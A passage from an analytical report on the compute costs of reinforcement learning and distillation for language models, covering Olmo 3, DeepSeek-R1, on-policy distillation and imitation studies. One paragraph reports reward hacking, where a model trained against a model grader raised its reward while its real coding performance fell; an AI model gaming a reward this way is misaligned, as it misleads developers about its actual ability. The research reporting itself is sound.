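The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, trained everything itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for which Ai2 released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Ai2 then continued the best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, adding about 113,000 GPU-hours. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about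 the same as the 79.8% that DeepSeek reported for R1 less than a year earlier. On GPQA it scored 57.5%, well below R1's 71.5%.

Olmo 3 doesn't isolate the effect of published RL methods, because Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on long reasoning examples written by other models. The later RL stage added 5 to 6 points on two tests of complex reasoning and 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions.

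At the small end, the SimpleRL-Zoo project applied GRPO to ten open base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, estimate that the project's run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 cost about $600. In their tests, the run raised the model's scores from 58.6% to 65.6% on MATH and from 4.6% to 8.8% on AIME.

| | Parameters | Compute | AIME 2024 |
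|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion, downloaded | Half the training steps of DeepSeek's run on the same model | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32 billion, trained from scratch | About 1.5 million H100-hours for all stages | 80.6% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 7 billion, downloaded | About $600 (estimate) | 8.8% |

The evaluations differ in their settings, so only large differences between these scores mean much.

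### The experiments that remain

Most developers publish only the cost of the final run, but Ai2 is an exception. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the whole Olmo 3 family, which has models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million GPU-hours. Final runs used only 1.49 million of those hours. The other 82% went to failed runs, searches for good settings and comparisons of data mixtures. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip, used to generate synthetic data.

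Development took a larger share of the compute in the RL stage. It used about 1.3 million GPU-hours, roughly eleven times the 115,000 or so used for the final RL runs. Ai2 did this work after DeepSeek, ByteDance and others had published their recipes. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of RL for language models is poorly developed, so they have to run several experiments to find the best settings for each base model.

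If DeepSeek had needed experiments in the same proportion as Ai2, the full cost of R1's post-training would have been about $3.6 million, not $294,000. This is only an illustration. Ai2 builds new datasets and methods for other researchers to use, so a developer that only wanted a working model could probably manage with fewer experiments, but DeepSeek had fewer published results to work from.

Adaptation also takes more compute as developers add stages. In an earlier study of models that Ai2 built mainly by pretraining, experiments took about half the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, each of which has its own settings and data to work out. They count at least six rounds of development for Olmo 3, compared with one for a model that only goes through pretraining. A follower that reads about a new stage doesn't have to invent it, but does have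 to run another round of experiments.

### Are the cheap gains of early 2025 still there?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL used about 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Leading developers have since used far more, and the same paper reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. RL has grown in smaller projects too. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it took about 96,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the hours used for pretraining, and Morrison and colleagues expect the share to rise as developers train models to use tools over many steps.

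Most of this compute goes to generating answers, and a better update rule does little to reduce that work. During training, Olmo 3's reasoning models produced answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that update the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time while waiting for them.

What the extra compute buys depends on how far training has already gone. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that the share of held-out problems a model solves follows a curve of this form:

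R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the model's score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper's best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, a run that stops at half of C_mid gets 20% of the possible gain, one that stops at C_mid gets 50%, one at twice C_mid gets 80%, and one at four times C_mid gets 94%. Going from four to eight times C_mid would add less than five percentage points.

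A developer that starts RL on a fresh base model is on the steep part of this curve, which is why R1-Zero improved so much with so little compute. The leader had also used relatively little compute on RL at that point. Once a run nears its ceiling, further progress requires raising the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it with longer answers, larger batches and a larger model. Their larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of its RL compute. But all of these changes take more compute, and a larger model also needs more pretraining.

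A base model that has never had RL can now make its first gains with even less compute. Akgül and colleagues compared models before and after RL and found that the two preferred different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, usually where the base model was unsure how to continue. The RL-trained model's preferred token was nearly always among the base model's top five choices. The researchers concluded that RL mostly teaches a model to choose better among continuations it already considers likely, and they used that idea to build a method that needs less compute.

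The ReasonMaxxer method has the base model attempt 150 mathematics problems 20 times each, and keeps 50 that the model solves only some of the time. It then finds the tokens where the base model was most uncertain. At those tokens, training makes the choices in correct attempts more probable and the choices in wrong attempts less probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour everywhere else. Training adjusts a small add-on to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The procedure costs between $4 and $25. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it reached 70.6% on MATH, above SimpleRL-Zoo's 65.6% and slightly below the 73.2% of another RL project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose run cost an estimated $6,300.

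These savings probably apply only to the easiest part of the gains. In the same tests, the two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B solved only 6.7% of AIME problems and ReasonMaxxer solved 11.7%, whereas DAPO training had brought the same base model to 50%. ReasonMaxxer therefore matched RL runs that were much weaker on hard problems than the best public recipe. Like GRPO, ReasonMaxxer also cannot learn from a problem that the base model always fails.

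A follower can still get the gains that took little compute in early 2025, but they no longer bring it close to the leader. When RL took less than 4% of pretraining compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could do nearly as much RL as the leader. As the leader uses more compute for RL, the ratio between their compute matters in RL much as it does in pretraining.

### Can learning from the leader close a tenfold gap?

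Economists call it a spillover when one company benefits from another's research without paying for it. In AI, this happens through papers, gossip, researchers who change employers, and engineers who reconstruct a method from public hints. Epoch AI accepts that spillovers exist but argues that they are too weak to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Its simplest argument is that even a company that understood the leader's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. With a tenfold compute gap, getting each method three months late would raise the predicted lag from 7.1 months to about 8.8.

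Epoch AI also points out that followers still use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. The table restates Denain and Wu's estimates as ratios and adds Ai2's measurements.

| | Experiments and other research, per unit spent on final runs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.4 |
| Zhipu AI | 7.1 |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax | 3.4 |

The first, second and fourth rows measure money, and Ai2's row measures GPU-hours. The ratios would probably be lower if they counted the arithmetic operations performed, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, according to Denain and Wu.

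These ratios show that adaptation remains expensive, but they are weaker evidence of how much followers save. Zhipu AI spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. Excluding final runs, they spent about $190 million and $4.5 billion, so Zhipu AI spent roughly a twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI on finding out what works. Its final runs were also much smaller, which keeps its ratio high. A follower could therefore skip most of the leader's experiments and still have a similar ratio. The comparison exaggerates the saving because OpenAI's total includes research on products and ideas that Zhipu AI may never have needed, but some of the saving is probably real.

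Leaders also learn from what followers publish. Khatri and colleagues at Meta assembled their recipe, ScaleRL, from existing methods. The loss function came from MiniMax, which has far less compute than Meta, as did a fix for small numerical mismatches between the chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model. That fix, computing the model's last layer more precisely, raised the ceiling A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one of their experiments. MiniMax spent the resources to find the problem, and Meta's researchers learned the fix by reading about it. They then published results from their own 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, which MiniMax can read in turn.

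Epoch AI cites an economics estimate that a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology is associated with a 2% to 3% rise in a firm's own market value. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor proxy for model quality, so the estimate gives at most a sense of scale.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a major competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's exact architecture and training procedure on the same day that the team's paper came out. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well the predicted shapes match the real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as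 much training compute.

A small team got most of the way with an outline, which suggests that knowing what works helps a great deal. But the missing details evidently mattered too, since the team was still ten points short. The compute gap was only about twofold, so this case doesn't show whether an outline would be enough with a tenth of the compute.

Followers can also improve methods themselves. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot reported that changes to the model's design and better training and data recipes made it about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, traces one of the design changes through public research. Kimi Delta Attention, which lets the model look back over earlier text with less compute, resembles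 Gated DeltaNet, a design researchers introduced in late 2024. Recent models from Qwen and Nvidia use related designs.

If the leaders had not improved, a 2.5-fold gain would have cut a tenfold gap to fourfold. But Epoch AI guesses that methods across the field improve about tenfold a year, and if so, a 2.5-fold gain in a year may be no larger than the leaders' own. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI's includes post-training and Moonshot does not say exactly what it measured. Moonshot has published much of what it changed, which makes its advantage hard to keep.

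K3 was still closer to the frontier than earlier Chinese models. Lambert put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine, and credited good execution and the fact that catching up takes fewer resources than inventing something new. He also noted that Chinese developers had fewer customers to serve until recently, which let them use a larger share of their chips for training. If so, their disadvantage in training compute is smaller than their total spending suggests, and K3 came close partly because the compute gap was less than tenfold.

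## How is a model trained on another model's reasoning?

A developer that uses a published method doesn't have to invent it, but still has to run it on its own model. It can avoid much of that work by training on text that a stronger model has already written. People usually call this distillation, although the word originally meant something narrower.

### Matching a teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean looked for a way to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small one that would need less compute to run. People now call the large network the teacher and the small one the student.

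An image-classification network gives a probability to every category, including the wrong ones. Given a photo of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a much smaller one. The photo's label gives only the correct category, so a student network trained to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities gets more information from each photo than one trained on labels.

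The probabilities of wrong answers are often so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by softening them. A network first computes a raw score z for each category and then converts the scores into probabilities. They divided every score by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.97%, 0.03% and 0.0006%. At T = 4 they are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the difference between the two wrong answers is now large enough to affect the student. The student learns by minimising this loss:

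L = (1 − w) × T² × ( −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ ) + w × ( −log q_correct )

Here pⱼ is the teacher's probability for category j and qⱼ is the student's, both at temperature T. The sum is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The second term is ordinary training on the correct label, with q_correct computed at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when this term's weight, w, was small. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the first term's effect on the student by roughly that amount.

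"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network trained only on labels made 146 errors on the test set, and the large teacher made 67. When the small network also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. The student was then trained without any 3s. After one parameter was adjusted, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

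### From probabilities to text

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so a developer can apply the same loss at every position in a text. The Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, according to Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). At that size, the teacher's full output for a 5,000-token answer would be about 758 million probabilities, but someone who uses a commercial model through its ordinary interface gets only the 5,000 tokens. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation in the original sense is impossible through such an interface because the provider doesn't expose the probabilities.

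Machine translation researchers had already found a way to train a student without the teacher's probabilities. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush wanted the student to imitate whole translations instead of single words. Matching the teacher's probability for every possible translation would mean summing over too many sentences to be practical, so they had the teacher search for its best translation of each training sentence and trained the student on the results as ordinary examples. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field, classes this as a way of creating extra training data, since it needs no human translations.

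A student trained only on the teacher's text can still learn the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, a student that trains on enough samples will see the first about seven times in ten. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But each sample shows only one choice at each position, so the student needs more text than it would if it could see the probabilities.

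Training on text also works when the teacher and student have different vocabularies, whereas matching probabilities token by token requires them to have the same one. DeepSeek used R1's training examples to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which divide text into tokens in their own ways. Epoch AI describes these students as having had access to the teacher's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes only supervised fine-tuning on text. If that was the whole method, anyone who could collect the same text could have followed the same procedure.

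### Collecting reasoning traces and training on them

A developer starts with questions that are hard enough to need reasoning and have answers it can check. DeepSeek's final set had 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. Mathematics and code made up 75% of the examples but 92% of the tokens, because reasoning about them takes more text than answering everyday requests. DeepSeek took its mathematics questions from competitions held before 2023 and removed examples that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a test question. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases.

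Next, the teacher answers each question several times and writes out its reasoning in full. Repeated attempts matter most for hard questions. If the teacher solves a question 20% of the time, eight attempts have about an 83% chance of including at least one correct answer. The teacher here was Dev2, an unfinished version of R1, although DeepSeek's paper says in one place that R1 generated the examples.

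The developer then throws away the bad attempts. Where possible, DeepSeek used a program to compare the final answer with a known one. For answers that were hard to compare automatically, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the new response, and had it label the response correct or incorrect. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Length also matters, because the students could process at most 32,768 tokens at a time in training, so a longer trace would lose its ending. None of these checks covers the individual steps, so a trace with a mistake in the middle can pass if it ends with the right answer.

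Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student to predict the trace and the answer, one token at a time. If x is the question and yₜ is token t of the teacher's text, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

At each position, the student receives the teacher's earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. DeepSeek trained on the data for two or three passes in batches of 64 examples, or about 12,600 updates per pass. It used no RL on these students, although it expected RL to improve them considerably.

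Many others have copied the procedure. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, the public datasets typically consist of mathematics or coding problems, each with one or more checked traces from R1. Copying it was easy because R1 shows its reasoning, whereas several leading developers hide their models' reasoning. However, Interconnects notes that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and it regards choosing and mixing such data as a separate research problem.

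### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

One of DeepSeek's published examples asks for the only whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is also a whole number. A student model trained only on this question and its answer, 12, can do little except memorise the answer, because no single step leads from the question to it.

The trace breaks that leap into small steps. It first derives the minimum, √(n⁴ + 289), and calls it m, so m² − n⁴ = 289. The left side factors into (m − n²)(m + n²). Since 289 can be written only as 1 × 289 or 17 × 17, and the second option would make n zero, n must be 12. The trace ends by checking that 12⁴ + 289 is 145². Most of these steps are easy to predict from the ones before them, at least for a model that learned algebra in pretraining. The student is also trained, at thousands of positions in the text, on when to check a result and what to try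 next.

Ordinary worked solutions help less with this. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek argues that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. This fits the finding by Akgül and colleagues that RL mostly teaches a model to choose better among continuations it already considers likely. If the base model can already produce most of the necessary steps, a modest number of traces may be enough to teach it to combine them. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), training on 920 traces from R1 raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%.

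A trace cannot easily supply knowledge the student lacks, though. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. For instance, a student will gain less from a trace that relies on chemistry it has never learned.

### Rewriting, grading and demonstrating

Developers can also use a stronger model to improve data they already have, rather than to write the reasoning that the student imitates. For R1's cold-start examples, DeepSeek-V3 also turned each reasoning trace into a clean solution, with instructions not to add steps or try to solve the problem itself. Alibaba used its older Qwen2 models to score the quality of pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and sort it by subject, so it could include fewer shopping and entertainment pages and more science. It also took long texts from its pretraining data and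 generated questions that those texts would answer. This produced examples of long responses, which are otherwise scarce.

In both cases the stronger model belonged to the same company, but a developer that is behind could pay to use a rival's model in the same way. Interconnects considers most distillation to be of this fairly harmless kind, in which developers generate many tokens to get a few good ones.

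A developer can also use a strong model as a grader. RL on mathematics needs only a known answer, but there is no such answer for an essay or a piece of legal advice. The developer can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain, with points for each item. For a summary of a contract, the rubric might give two points for naming the parties and three for stating the termination date. The strong model reads each response and awards the points. A response that gives only the date would get 3 out of 5, or a reward of 0.6, which GRPO can use just as it uses a 1 or a 0 from an automatic check.

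Grading every response with another developer's model would take a lot of requests. R1-Zero's training, for example, involved 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. A developer can make far fewer requests by having the strong model judge a limited number of responses, then training a separate reward model to reproduce those judgements. DeepSeek did this for helpfulness, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. V3 compared two responses to each prompt four times, with their order changed at random in case it favoured whichever came first, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. That required at least 264,000 judgements, about a twentieth of the number needed to grade every answer in a run like R1-Zero's.

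Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric grading and other tasks in more than 150,000 exchanges. According to Interconnects, it is extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was grading a live RL run this way, given how widely it had spread its access. The number of exchanges would be more consistent with a small experiment or with training data for a reward model.

Model graders are also more open to reward hacking than automatic checks. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek found that a language model judged reliably when it could compare a short answer with a reference, but much less reliably on long, open-ended writing. A follower that obtains a better grader can train on more kinds of task, but it still has to limit how long it trains on each.

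The third use is to demonstrate long tasks that involve tools. In programming, for example, a model reads and edits files, runs tests and reacts to the results. A record of these steps is called a trajectory. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) used Qwen3-Coder-30B to attempt 500 programming tasks, then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on the successful trajectories. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 8.6% to 10.8%. The gain is small, but the training was intended only as a cold start, partly because the two models call tools in different formats. The trajectories show the student what a competent attempt looks like, and 500 tasks cover few of the ways an attempt can go wrong.

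### On-policy distillation

A student trained on traces learns from the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a situation its training didn't cover, and it may make further mistakes. This is a bigger problem in longer texts. Thinking Machines compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

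On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student do the writing. It works as follows:

1. The student answers a question, and the developer records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the student's answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. Each token gets a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
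4. An RL update makes tokens with a high reward more probable and tokens with a low reward less probable.

In symbols, the student minimises

L = E [ Σₜ ( log πₛ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_T(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

where πₛ is the student's probability, π_T is the teacher's, and E is the average over answers y that the student writes itself. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student and the teacher agree completely. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.6. If the teacher would have given it 0.6 too, the reward is zero. If the teacher would have given it only 0.006, the reward is −log 100, or about −4.6, and the update makes the token much less likely.

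In GRPO, by contrast, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the answer is, while the information in token-level scores grows with the answer's length. In one example from Thinking Machines, a student wrongly treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed from everything before it.

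Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's traces. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised the score from the same starting point to 74.4%. Neither total includes training the teacher, so the tenfold saving is available only to developers who already have one. The comparison also uses a small model, and small models tend to gain less from RL.

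Thinking Machines obtained a similar result. Its student scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 of another model's responses, and 70% after further on-policy distillation on about 77,000 questions. The company estimated that reaching 70% by training on responses alone would have taken about 2 million of them. By its count, on-policy distillation took about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, including the teacher's share. Training the student on 2 million responses would have taken 1.5 × 10^21, or nine times as many, and about 30 times as many if the teacher had to write the responses first. Nobody ran that comparison, and the company extrapolated the 2 million figure from the trend in smaller runs. It also counted the operations of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the teacher it actually used had 8 billion parameters and worked slightly better.

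*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into the student's answer, presumably because the text looks less and less like something the teacher would write. This weakens the method on long reasoning, which is also where students trained on traces have the most trouble.

The main obstacle for a follower is that on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities. An interface that returns only the teacher's own text doesn't provide the probabilities the teacher would assign to the student's text. Many implementations also need the teacher's probabilities for tokens other than the one the student chose. The implementation in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities for the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large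 Language Models* (2026) notes that querying the teacher for a subset like this has less overhead than querying it for the whole vocabulary.

In practice, developers run the teacher on their own chips. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* used four machines with eight chips each, one for running the teacher, two for generating the student's text and one for updating the student. A follower can do the same with its own larger model or a downloaded open-weight one, but not with a leader's closed model. A follower can also combine several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that sends each question to a teacher specialised in its subject.

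So developers mainly use the form of distillation that takes the least compute to pass abilities between their own models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral all treat distillation as the standard way to train their smaller reasoning models. To learn directly from a rival's closed model, a developer has to train on text that the model produces.

### What distillation costs

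Training a model on text takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, according to a common rule of thumb used in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Two of these operations compute the model's prediction, and four compute how to adjust its parameters.

DeepSeek's largest Qwen student has 32 billion parameters and trained on roughly 4 billion tokens. One pass therefore takes about

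6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations.

That is about 5,000 times less than the 4 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for R1. DeepSeek used slightly more data and went through it two or three times, so a better estimate is 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 operations, or about 1,600 to 2,400 times less than for R1.

But the student was not built from nothing. Alibaba had pretrained its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the size of the pretraining dataset as 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model went through all of it once, its pretraining took

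6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, one pass | 4 billion | 8 × 10^20 |
| Distillation, two or three passes over the full data | 9 to 13 billion | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Pretraining of the student, Qwen2.5-32B | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining of the teacher, DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| All of R1's training | – | 4 × 10^24 |

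Pretraining the student therefore took about as much compute as pretraining the teacher, and well over a thousand times as much as distilling it. Alibaba doesn't give the number of tokens for each size of model, so the estimate could be off, but not by enough to change the comparison. DeepSeek's distillation appears to need very little compute because Alibaba had already pretrained the student and let anyone download it.

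The fairer comparison is with R1's post-training, which took 147,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the student on that data took another 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours, if the chips ran at 23% of peak speed, as Epoch AI estimates they did in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Generating the traces therefore took more compute than training on them. Together, the two steps took about a twentieth as much compute as R1's post-training, though the student scored somewhat lower than R1.

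Buying the traces would also have been affordable. At DeepSeek's January 2025 price for R1, $2.20 per million tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $9,500. At OpenAI's price for o1, $60 per million, they would cost about $260,000, but OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so it wasn't for sale. Discarded attempts would add to both figures.

A follower that pretrains its own base model still pays most of the cost when it uses distillation. R1's post-training added only about 5% to the cost of DeepSeek-V3, so replacing all of it with distillation would have saved less than that. The saving grows as developers put a larger share of their compute into RL and the experiments that precede it. Those experiments were the largest part of what Ai2 spent on Olmo 3's RL stage, and a follower with good traces could skip at least some of them.

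## How capable are models trained on a stronger model's reasoning?

Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher model's text takes little compute, but it helps a developer catch up only if the student gains much of the teacher's ability. The first careful test, in 2023, suggested that the student would not.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and reported that they performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. The developers of one model, Vicuna, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims more strictly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from one sharing website, and fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150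 million tokens of this text.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated the imitators' answers as equal or better about 70% of the time. But the imitators did no better than the models they started from on three automatic tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; HumanEval, which has short programming tasks; and Natural Questions, which has questions about facts found in Wikipedia. More imitation data didn't help on any of them.

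The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also did so in 13% of cases before the training and 81% afterwards. GPT-4 judged 57% of the model's answers to have an authoritative tone before the training and 98% afterwards. Crowd workers often lacked the expertise or time to check the facts, so a confident wrong answer could look as good to them as a correct one.

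Imitation worked better on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and fine-tuned models on those alone. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
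| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad conversations made both models worse at recalling facts. Training on the targeted questions closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. Part of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, since the test accepts only exact matches.

Starting from a larger base model improved the scores more than adding imitation data did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use it. They advised open-model developers to build better base models rather than imitate ChatGPT.

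### What changed with reasoning traces

Two years later, in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave almost the same explanation for a success. They fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 reasoning traces, and it became much better at mathematics. They suggest that the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining, and that the traces merely activated its ability to reason.

The two findings are compatible. If fine-tuning draws out knowledge and skills a model already has, it should help little with facts the model never learned and a lot with problems that need familiar steps in the right order. The student models had also improved. Qwen2.5, which many of the 2025 experiments used, had learned far more mathematics in pretraining than the open models of 2023.

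DeepSeek fine-tuned all its students on the same 800,000 examples, and their scores show how much a student's size matters. The table gives the scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, in per cent.

| | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
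| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within 3 points of R1 on MATH, 7 on AIME and 9 on GPQA. Although the student is much smaller overall, it does nearly as much arithmetic per token, because R1 is a mixture of experts and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token.

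Smaller students score lower, but the drop varies by benchmark. From 32 billion parameters to 1.5 billion, the score falls by 10 points on MATH, 28 on GPQA and 44 on AIME. MATH is now too easy to separate these models well. DeepSeek points out that its smallest student beats GPT-4o on mathematics, but that student scored 34% on GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 50% and guessing among the four options gives 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, it solved 17% and GPT-4o solved 33%.

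In an essay, Epoch AI interprets the table as a sign that distillation gets progressively harder as the student gets smaller relative to its teacher. The writer would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

These scores reflect both what the student learned from the traces and what it could already do. *RLKD* (2025) reports that distillation raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's MATH score from 55% to 92% and its GPQA score from 29% to 48%. However, Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version of the same base model already scored 82% on MATH, so the traces were responsible for only about 10 points of that gain. The ordinary version scored 30% on GPQA, barely above the base model, so the traces contributed more there.

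Distillation also beat RL on the same base model. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps, and the resulting model scored 47% on AIME, 55% on GPQA and 40% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version scored 73%, 62% and 57%. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, the student trained on 920 of R1's traces also beat the DAPO model on AIME, by about 11 points. Some of the 920 questions came from earlier AIME contests, which probably helped its AIME score. But its GPQA score also rose, from 35% to 60%. So few examples can't have taught it much science, so it must have learned to make better use of knowledge it already had.

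### How many examples does a student need?

Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 examples from 59,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace written by a Google Gemini model. They dropped every question that the 7-billion- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 could already solve, then drew from 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces. They used the examples to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

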